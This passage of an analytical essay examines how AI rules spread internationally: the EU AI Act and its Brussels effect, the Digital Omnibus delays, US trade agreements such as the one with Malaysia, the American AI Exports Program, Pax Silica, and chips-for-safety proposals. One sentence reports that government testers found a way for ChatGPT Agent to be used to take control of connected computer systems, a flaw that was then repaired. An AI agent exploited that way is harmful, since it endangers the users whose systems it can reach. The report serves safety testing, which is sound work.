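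The Act best meets the condition of inelasticity. An AI developer can't escape the Act by leaving Europe, because it applies to foreign companies whose systems produce results used there. A tax on share dealing, by contrast, can be avoided by dealing in another city. Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that a provider can still avoid the duties for high-risk systems by declaring, without outside confirmation, that its system doesn't pose a high risk. Developers of systemic-risk models have less freedom, because the computing threshold or a Commission decision determines whether a model falls into that category.

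### Can a developer keep the safety measures in Europe?

The remaining condition, non-divisibility, has caused the most disagreement. It is easiest to judge when a product is either very easy or very hard to divide by market. A company can stop selling a prohibited system in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, and a supplier that already builds a different system for each government can easily build one to European requirements. In contrast, Siegmann and Anderljung describe products that a developer would have to split early in their design and then maintain as two separate sets of software. For these products, selling the compliant version everywhere may be cheaper.

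It is harder to tell whether the AI Act's rules for frontier models will spread beyond the EU. In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph contrasts the Act with the EU's data protection law. To comply with that law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data, and after that they saved nothing by keeping a weaker system for other countries. With AI, training the model is the expensive part, and developers can sell the same trained model everywhere, changing only the paperwork for each market. A developer can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum that local law requires.

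Iradukunda (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in an article on how countries in the Global South could use the Code. She argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products around it. Because making a different model for each market is expensive, the Code becomes a worldwide minimum for the developers that sign it.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU comes to require safeguards that change the model and specifies them early enough to affect development. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many of the Code's measures are safeguards of this kind.

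| Duty | What a developer can keep in Europe | What can reach people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The report to the regulator | Changes to the model that follow from the results |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | A separate European variant, at some cost | The safer behaviour, if there is only one model |
| Filters and monitoring around a model | Almost everything, since a developer can switch them on by region | Only what the developer chooses to keep on |
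| Protecting the model from theft | Very little | Most of the benefit, since a thief could use a stolen model anywhere |
| Reporting incidents | The report itself | Repairs that the developer makes to a shared model |

Iradukunda seems right about theft and about refusals trained into a shared model. Christoph is right about reports, and his argument also applies to filters. If a developer can reduce the risk of a cyberattack to an acceptable level by screening requests, it can screen them in Paris but not in Lagos. It probably has commercial reasons to use the same filters everywhere, but the Act doesn't force it to. Researchers could test whether it does by sending the same dangerous requests to the same model from different countries and comparing the answers.

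Identical answers would show that the protection had spread, but not that the EU had caused it, since a frontier developer may refuse to help with biological weapons for fear of a scandal or a lawsuit at home. Evidence of the Code's influence would be a developer adding a safeguard when the Code required it and then applying it in countries that had no such requirement.

The EU's evaluation paperwork can also spread to other countries. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph proposes a standard summary for every evaluation. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Japan or Australia could then decide whether to rely on the European test instead of ordering another. Without a common format, a developer might have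 to prepare five different packages. This kind of export would depend on EU compliance being cheap to reuse, whereas the usual account has a large market forcing strict rules on everyone. It would also appeal mainly to countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer to pay for its own testing system, because the work would train local evaluators.

### The 2022 forecast

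Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT and two years before the Act became law. They tentatively expected parts of the EU's regime to spread through both companies and foreign legislation. Their main candidates were high-risk systems, which then made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, particularly medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric traits. They thought spread was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets tend to be regional.

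They also saw that general-purpose models might be affected, although the Commission's draft didn't class them as high-risk. A developer might want any product built on its model to meet EU requirements by default, and legislators might add specific rules for such models, which the legislators later did.

Much of the forecast about companies can't be tested yet, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. But Siegmann and Anderljung cited the EU's regulatory capacity as a reason to expect a Brussels effect, and the EU's difficulty in getting those duties ready is evidence against that part of their reasoning.

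### What companies disclose

The most cited evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected information on AI governance from 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a visible and significant Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

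The percentage represents a small number of companies. Only 13% of the sample, or about 386 companies, had any formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% (about 205) cited the Act, and 47% of that group (roughly 96) were non-EU firms. Non-EU firms that cited the Act therefore made up about 3% of the sample. American companies were 35% of them, or perhaps 34 firms.

A company headquartered outside the EU can still be bound by the Act. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act are not legally obliged to follow it, but many of the American firms had a significant European business, and the Act binds them there. They may simply be obeying the law, which Greenleaf counts separately from voluntary adoption.

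A company can also cite the Act in its annual report without having redesigned its hiring software or changed anything else about how it uses AI. Hajdari's other figures suggest that practice lags well behind policy. Only 12.4% of companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

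Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU ones on basics such as board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have influenced them, but it is equally possible that well-organised companies both govern AI carefully and keep track of foreign law. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) proposes a better measure: whether people can tell when a company is using AI on them, challenge harmful results and hold someone to account. To test for the Brussels effect, the important comparison would be between the same company's customers inside and outside Europe.

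### Few legislatures have copied the Act

Fewer foreign legislatures have passed similar laws than the forecast implied. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, both of which had stalled. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. In mid-2026, Schwab and colleagues still listed bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria as in committee.

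Bologa's description suggests that South Korea, the usual example of a country that followed Brussels, adopted the AI Act's vocabulary but with much weaker requirements and penalties. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and don't need an outside audit. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the most serious breaches of the AI Act can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

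Siegmann and Anderljung expected legislation to spread most easily to states that trade heavily with the EU, since incompatible rules would hinder that trade. Switzerland and the United Kingdom count against that prediction. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt the EU's single-market legislation in return for access to the market. Its case is therefore better evidence of the obligations of membership than of the appeal of the Act's content.

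Bologa gathers several explanations for the lack of imitation. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo thinks the Act is too complicated to copy, because it combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. The EU also legislated before international bodies had settled on an approach, and it made companies pay for much of the compliance work before they could sell anything. When governments copied the EU's data protection law, they had broadly agreed that privacy needed protection, but many of them expect AI to do more good than harm.

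Crum treats this less as a competition, arguing that the Act suits "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions facing an uncertain problem try their own solutions, watch one another's results and copy selectively. On this view, South Korea's selective borrowing is normal, and the EU should expect to borrow in return. Crum's account fits the evidence on legislation better than the Brussels effect does, but it is harder to refute because it allows for both convergence and lasting differences.

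### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has delayed many of the results that other states could learn from. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
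| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen denying that the EU was backing down, but also mentions lobbying by American and European technology firms and concerns from Washington. Both explanations can be true, since the late standards gave companies that wanted a delay a respectable argument for one.

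Besides loosening the rules, the Omnibus added a prohibition on AI systems designed to produce intimate images of people without their consent. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. Raposo, in Verfassungsblog, welcomes the new prohibition but complains that the EU otherwise changed the dates and left faults in the design. Standards that must serve hospitals, schools and police forces alike may still be of little use to any of them in December 2027.

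A lesser-known provision could weaken the Act for longer than the delay itself. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that goes on the market before the new date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have an extra sixteen months to release recruitment software that may escape the full requirements even in Europe, which would leave them with no compliant version to offer elsewhere.

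The delay makes the Act less attractive to foreign legislators. There is no record of whether the high-risk duties work or what they cost, and a country that copied them today could find itself enforcing them before the EU does. A government with few technical staff might also conclude that, if the EU couldn't prepare the standards and authorities in time, it has little chance of doing so itself. *Reading Between the Lines*, written by the law firm King & Spalding for companies outside the EU, calls the need for an extension a "structural deficiency". The firm's clients have an interest in hearing that, but a cautious legislator could reach the same view.

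The damage has limits. For general-purpose models, the duties and the power to fine are both in force. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, therefore goes too far for these models when it suggests that great-power rivalry has reversed the effect. A delay can also help a country that was never going to copy the text word for word, because it learns which parts proved hard to carry out. The delay also weakens the argument that the Act explains why Europe lags in AI. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in April 2026 that this was unlikely, since many of the law's provisions had not taken effect.

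### What the EU stands to gain

European leaders wanted influence abroad from the start. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an AI equivalent of the EU's data protection law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, and that many expected a lasting economic advantage from being first. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that their main motive was to protect people in the EU.

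It is hard to see how the EU would gain economically in frontier AI. American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European ones three, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. If the Code's duties spread, the companies that save money by complying only once will mostly be American. The EU gains in other ways. Its residents are safer if nobody anywhere can use a model to design a pathogen, and European companies that build on foreign models get better information about them. The Commission also gains a say in how foreign companies develop a technology that Europe mostly buys.

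The commercial interest is easier to find in high-risk products. Europe makes many medical devices, lifts and machines that will contain AI, and its manufacturers would benefit if other countries accepted the same tests. The motive for exporting the Act may therefore differ between its chapters.

The EU has also promoted its approach directly, through ordinary diplomacy rather than market size. While the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was negotiating a treaty on AI, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. Almada and Radu report that, under the draft instructions, the Commission was to push for a risk-based treaty fully compatible with the AI Act. This is better evidence that the EU intended to export its approach than anything companies or foreign parliaments have done.

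Almada and Radu think this kind of success could work against the EU's own values. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Those methods work best when someone can estimate how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. They work less well for hard-to-measure harms to rights, or for many small intrusions that are serious only in combination. The Act also leaves much of the detail to companies and private standards bodies, which have to translate ideas such as non-discrimination into technical specifications.

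Most other countries face no such limit on their powers and could write a law based directly on rights. If they copy the Act because it is prestigious or because they lack experts, they take on a weakness that the EU accepted for a constitutional reason that doesn't apply to them. Companies could spread the same weakness without any legislation, since customers may assume that a product with European certification respects their rights. The EU also risked weakening the Council of Europe's treaty, which could have provided the missing protection for rights, by steering it towards the Act.

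The argument is convincing where a country copies the Act instead of passing a better law. It is less convincing where the country would otherwise have had no AI law, because an imperfect check on recruitment software may still protect applicants. Hajdari notes that the Act does contain some direct protection, because it will require certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights before they start using them. The Omnibus has postponed that duty along with the others.

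The danger is also limited by the Act's influence, which Almada now expects to be smaller. *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (Almada, 2026) concludes that the Act is unlikely to become the world's "gold standard" and that copying it may be neither necessary nor sufficient to address most countries' concerns.

### The five tests

The EU follows its own template, though less fully than the 2024 text of the Act suggested. The duties now in force for frontier models place little burden on the EU because it has so few frontier developers of its own. The high-risk duties would place a heavier burden on European companies and governments, but the EU has postponed them. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, which remain the responsibility of member states.

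The AI Act's burden on frontier developers falls mostly on foreign companies. The EU has hardly any frontier AI industry of its own to protect, so this does not look like protectionism. The Act's rules for high-risk products also burden European manufacturers.

Which risks the Act addresses in another state depends on whether that state copies the statute or the Act spreads there through companies. The Elcano Royal Institute compared the Act with nine kinds of malicious use and found that it covered only one extensively, surveillance and oppression by states. It covered four others partially and four, including biological weapons, not at all or only through general duties. This slightly understates the coverage of the European system as a whole, because the Code does name biological weapons. But a parliament that copies the statute gets neither the Code nor the other EU laws on cybersecurity,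 online platforms and abusive images that fill many of the gaps. If the Act spreads through companies instead, safeguards on frontier models may come with the product, but the bans on surveillance do not, because a company can sell a prohibited system wherever it remains legal.

South Korea chose which parts of the Act to adopt, but foreign parliaments have no vote on what a developer agrees with the AI Office. Siegmann and Anderljung advised foreign governments to take part while the EU was still drafting its rules. This advice is sensible, but it is easier for Japan to follow than for Kenya.

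A country that refuses to copy the Act loses little. Its exporters must meet EU requirements for what they sell in Europe whether or not their own parliament adopts them, and the EU has not shut Switzerland or the United Kingdom out of its market for choosing differently. There is some pressure, since Swiss officials want their rules to be compatible so that domestic firms don't suffer. But it comes from the cost of complying with two sets of rules, not from a threat, so a government that adopts the Act probably wants it.

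## Export through trade deals and technology sales: the United States

The United States can impose tariffs on countries that refuse its requests, whereas a country loses little by not copying the AI Act. Unlike the AI Act, the American requests are mostly for limits on regulation, which a government can accept in a trade agreement without passing a law on AI. Washington also helps American companies sell their technology abroad, with a few rules attached to the sales.

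### The agreement with Malaysia

Donald Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia accepted obligations on subjects from cheese names to shipbuilding, and the United States agreed to apply a revised tariff rate to Malaysian goods. Four of the main articles would limit a future Malaysian AI law or Malaysia's choice of partners, although none of the main articles mentions artificial intelligence.

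Article 3.2 bars Malaysia from measures that discriminate against American digital services. If Malaysia required every developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities, the law would treat all companies alike, but nearly all the companies affected would be American or Chinese. Malaysia would have a decent argument that this isn't discrimination, because the articles on digital services taxes and value-added tax prohibit discrimination "in law or in fact" and Article 3.2 lacks those words. A footnote also recognises Malaysia's "right to regulate in the public interest".

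Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult the United States before it enters a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Malaysia can read this as giving Washington no veto, since the article doesn't require American consent. But under Article 5.3, the United States may end its deal with Malaysia and restore the tariff rate it announced in April 2025 if Malaysia signs a new free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises the same interests and consultations fail. It is unclear whether a purely digital agreement would count as a preferential economic one, so a cautious ministry would probably ask Washington first. The consultation requirement matters for AI because digital trade agreements are one way governments settle common AI principles, as Singapore, Chile and New Zealand did in 2020.

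Article 3.4, on trade secrets, bars Malaysia from making American companies transfer or give access to "a particular technology", source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. Government purchases and some software for critical infrastructure are exempt. Regulators and courts may also demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action. Malaysia could therefore demand a product's code after an accident, but it would struggle to defend a licensing system that required every developer to open up its model before launch, when checks matter most for the gravest risks of frontier AI.

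The regulators' exception also fits AI badly. It covers source code and "an algorithm expressed in that source code", but a model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which are produced by training, not written as code. A company could argue that the ban protects its weights as proprietary knowledge and that the exception does not cover them. The negotiators may not have intended this, since they took the exception almost word for word from the trade agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018, when hardly anyone was thinking about regulating large models.

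Article 5.2 is the only clause that clearly transfers an American rule. Malaysia must align its rules with every unilateral US export control and keep Malaysian companies from undermining those controls. On one reading, this includes controls the United States adopts later. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own controls.

So far that promise appears to have brought little in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule published on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore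 equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

No tribunal settles disputes under the agreement. A party that thinks the other has broken it may review the terms and act under its own domestic law, after consultations "when practicable". Malaysia has good arguments about discrimination and source code, but it would have to persuade the US government, which is also the complainant. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice, but Malaysia would lose more by leaving because the US market is much larger than its own.

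### Nine similar agreements and a weaker tariff threat

CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), an explainer from a technology lobby group, compares this text to the US agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan. All ten forbid discrimination against American digital products, most in nearly the same words. The differences between the agreements show how much room the partners had to negotiate. CCIA hopes the agreements will become "a template for evergreen digital trade commitments" in later negotiations.

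| Partner | What sets its agreement apart |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | A footnote to the digital clause preserves the right to regulate in the public interest |
| Cambodia | It may not introduce a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce" |
| Bangladesh | The digital clause covers products but not services, and the United States may restore its tariffs if consultations over a breach fail |
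| Indonesia | Either side may request consultations if imports surge or its trade deficit with the other grows |
| El Salvador and Guatemala | No general clause on services accompanies the digital one |

Cambodia's clause goes furthest in limiting regulation, because Washington could consider a competition law an unreasonable restriction on American commerce even if the law treated every company alike. South Korea similarly commits, in a separate trade and investment deal, that American companies won't face "unnecessary barriers" in its digital laws, but that deal isn't binding. The Malaysian text has no similar provision, and its digital clause covers only discrimination.

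None of the ten agreements took effect on signature. Both governments must first complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. The agreement with Cambodia then takes effect immediately, while others have a waiting period of up to 90 days, as with Indonesia. In August 2026, CCIA was still describing what the digital provisions could achieve "if operationalized". The signatures are good evidence of what these governments would accept in return for lower tariffs, but much weaker evidence that any regulator has since changed its policies.

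In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind the April 2025 tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs. The Malaysian and Bangladeshi agreements both name the rates in that April order as the penalty. The US can still impose tariffs under other trade laws, and nearly all of the agreements expressly leave it free to do so for national security or against unfair trade. But those other laws generally require an investigation first or limit how long a tariff can last, which makes the threat slower to carry out and less certain.

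The ruling changed how much each partner gained from its agreement. Before April 2025, Malaysia faced neither the new tariffs nor the new duties. The tariff order left Malaysia worse off without a deal, and the agreement then offered partial relief from the order. Once the court removed the order's legal basis, Malaysia had less to lose by refusing than when it signed, so the same text became a worse bargain. A government that accepted Article 3.4 only to escape the tariff would now have reason to request changes, as Article 7.3 allows either side to do.

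### How the American AI Exports Program works

The United States uses trade agreements to restrain foreign regulators and the American AI Exports Program to try to win foreign customers. Trump created the programme by executive order in 2025. In 2026 his administration began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and renamed the programme to match. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules.

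The process begins with a group of companies that together can supply everything a foreign customer needs to run AI, even if they have no buyer yet. A company headquartered in the United States must lead the group as its "anchor member". No member may be based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The ban also covers subcontractors and the local firms that install and maintain the system in the buyer's country.

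Each package must cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for those models;
5. applications, in fields such as healthcare, farming or public administration.

If the hardware is at least 51% American by value, the package is presumed to meet the US-content part of the test, though a package below that threshold may still qualify and one above it may fail. For models, Americans must own at least 51% of the entity that holds the intellectual property. An exception lets an American company build a package around a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, provided that the model's developer isn't from China or another country of concern.

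Foreign companies can also play a larger role as "National Champion Enterprises". Such a company may supply most of the hardware or the model itself, but only for its home country and only if the Commerce Secretary decides that its role serves the American national interest. A French developer could supply the model in a package for France, for example, but not in one for Senegal.

The Commerce Secretary then applies a national-interest test to the package as a whole, in consultation with the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Officials weigh compliance with the programme's rules, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity, without a fixed scoring formula. A proposal has a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. None of the criteria mentions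 tests for dangerous capabilities or the rights of people in the buying country, though an official who wanted to consider these might do so under "other risk-mitigation considerations".

The US government helps the companies it selects sell their packages abroad. American diplomats present the packages to foreign governments, licensing officials may review the companies' chip exports sooner, and the government forwards their requests for finance to the relevant agencies. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

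Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced the first 33 packages on 16 November. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route, due to open for applications on 30 November, is for single deals and doesn't require all five layers.

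Much of this business may not depend on the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want Washington to treat it as economic statecraft rather than a way of approving "deals industry would pursue anyway". Salesforce, for example, says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Another foreign contract for the company would therefore be weak evidence that the programme had achieved anything.

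A package also includes less governance than a treaty or a statute. Its sellers must describe their privacy and security measures and follow American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones that suit the market. The buyer also gets whatever safeguards the developer trained into the model. These safeguards offer narrow protection, but they apply as soon as the system is running. However, the buyer's own government decides what the system is for, and it could use a secure, well-maintained system to watch protesters.

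### Promises of light regulation

The United States has also asked friendly governments to endorse its view of regulation in non-binding documents. In autumn 2025 it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. These memoranda commit the partners, in loose terms, to promoting "pro-innovation" AI policy frameworks. They also provide for closer cooperation between the US testing centre, then called CAISI, and each partner's AI safety institute.

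Cooperation between institutes is the part most likely to make people safer. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found a way to take control of computer systems that its ChatGPT Agent product could reach, and that the company had quickly repaired the flaw. The UK's institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A repair to a shared product also protects its users in Malaysia, whose government had no part in the tests. Washington doesn't limit such cooperation to friendly countries. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that US officials also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems with China.

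The Technology Prosperity Deals are easy to suspend. In December 2025, Washington paused its deal with Britain amid disagreements that included digital regulation and food standards. A partner that values joint testing may therefore hesitate to pass a digital law that Washington dislikes, even though the memorandum does not prohibit it.

By 2026 the pro-innovation pledge had become a standard text. India signed a version with the United States in February. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, summarized it in Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation* as a pledge by the two countries to "adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation and investment. The statement that 35 countries signed in June, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, repeats much of the same language about a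 "pro-growth regulatory environment", but it was evidently softened to suit a larger group. Its signatories only "support the adoption of" such policies, and its list of intended beneficiaries includes workers, citizens and communities as well as startups and platforms.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the June signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This matches Helberg's message at the signing that governments shouldn't approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". The declaration itself is vaguer and contains no criticism of strict rules. A government could honestly claim that a demanding safety law promotes investment because customers trust the result.

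### The San Francisco Declaration

The June statement came out of Pax Silica, the coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is mainly about supply chains, but it also calls trustworthy AI systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after its June summit. Its members are not all light regulators. The EU kept the AI Act when the Commission signed the founding declaration (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

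Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, written after the leaders' summit in Shenzhen, still put the number of signatories at ten.

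In the text, which Tulsa Today reproduced, the signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. It defines sensitive technologies as goods, software and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure covers the ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories also affirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on both. A footnote explains that, for some participants, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, which suggests that some partners were unwilling to adopt the new American name.

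Five working groups are to follow, on pro-innovation policy frameworks, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The last might take up model testing. The declaration itself does not require anyone to test models, report incidents or protect the people who use AI. It mentions "misuse" of sensitive technologies, but as a risk to the participants' economic and national security.

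Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. A non-binding text can shape policy if its working groups produce common definitions that officials later write into law. If Pax Silica exports AI rules, it will probably do so through its working group on policy frameworks, which has not yet published any results.

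### Do partners gain sovereignty?

American officials answer the complaint that these exports make other countries dependent. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (June 2026) quoted Helberg's case for "innovation sovereignty". He contrasted it with the "digital sovereignty" of the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he thought would lead countries to spend money duplicating one another's work. On this view, a country is more independent if it can build useful products on the best available technology than if it spends its budget on an inferior copy.

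The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar case in India in February. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists his offers of a role for partners' leading companies within American packages, volunteer experts to help install AI in public services, and finance through the World Bank and American lenders. These are real benefits for a country without enough chips, engineers or capital, and it would not get them by copying a regulation from Brussels.

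Some partners have adopted the argument. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, as saying that true technological sovereignty comes from "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances". Israel can contribute defence and cybersecurity expertise, which gives it some influence over what the alliance does. The argument is less convincing for a country that mainly supplies land or customers.

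In November, Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defended Pax Silica as the country's best chance to join the global discussion on AI, and said that Southeast Asian states should help decide where the technology goes instead of being "only customers". But the dispute at home was over a 1,620-hectare technology hub in Capas, north of Manila. Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) reports objections from students, who feared the country would be drawn deeper into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and from Indigenous and environmental groups worried about ancestral land and farming. Marcos replied that there was no deal yet, so there was no provision to protest against. This answer is weak because people who want to change a deal have to object before the government signs it.

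Partners may find Helberg's other descriptions of American aims less reassuring. In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, he describes a race for market share in which the United States must ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". In the same speech he accuses America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". A partner could accept his account of China and still notice that a global default also creates dependency. The San Francisco signatories promise to address "economic coercion", but the United States had obtained its trade agreements by announcing tariffs and then offering to reduce them.

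This doesn't mean every partner was coerced. Japan and the United Kingdom have advanced industries and their own reasons to worry about stolen technology and Chinese control of minerals. Signing also hasn't stopped countries from dealing with Beijing. The Standard reports that Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance within days of signing in San Francisco, and it lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the members of China's new AI organisation. It is unclear what "shall consult" requires in practice, but the clause did not prevent Malaysia from joining.

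### Chips in exchange for safety rules

The United States already attaches conditions to its chip exports to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports, requiring new licences or lowering their status in the export-control system. Several researchers have proposed using the same leverage to make AI safer.

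In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the leading AI states form a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and coordinating to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules, if necessary by denying them chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology with conditions.

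In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more formal plan, in which an international organisation would certify states' AI safety rules. Its members could restrict trade in AI products and refuse to sell chips to uncertified states. The organisation would certify governments, not individual companies, so each state would be responsible for supervising its own developers.

Both proposals use access to technology as leverage, much as the Malaysian agreement uses tariffs, but to strengthen regulation rather than limit it. Malaysia got better terms for agreeing not to impose certain requirements on American companies, whereas O'Keefe's plan would give a country chips for requiring more of developers. The United States would also have to change its own policy before the plan required anything of Malaysia, because an American government that is fighting its own states' AI laws could hardly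 lead a group whose members promise to regulate frontier AI at home.

Trager's scheme deals better with the exporter's self-interest, because an international body would judge compliance. An exporter that judges alone can overlook a good customer's failings while finding fault with a commercial rival. But the states that control chips would still have the most influence over the standards. A poor country might also lose access because it can't afford a regulator, even though nobody there is building anything dangerous.

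The rules also have to suit what the buyer does with the chips. A hospital network that uses them to run an existing model creates almost none of the risks of training a new frontier model. If the United States asked that network's government for a law on frontier training, the law would apply to nobody. Requirements on incident reporting and the security of large data centres would do more good, since thieves could steal model weights from any country that hosts them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 partly did this by linking larger chip allowances to security requirements. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

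The United States has since granted access through individual deals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announces exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration the same month, though the timing alone doesn't show that one was given in exchange for the other. A safety condition like O'Keefe's would have the most force in a purchase this large, because the buyer wants the chips badly and has few equally good suppliers.

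### The five tests applied to trade deals and technology sales

The United States takes on few firm obligations in its trade agreements. In the agreement with Malaysia, most of the clauses that matter for AI begin with "Malaysia shall", while those about the United States usually say what it "intends" to do or "may" do. The United States gives up nothing by promoting light regulation, which it already prefers. It also departs from that preference when it sees a security threat, as in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its newest models. Export controls, by contrast, also bind American chip companies, which lose Chinese customers as a result. That suggests Washington believes in the controls, though mainly for its own security.

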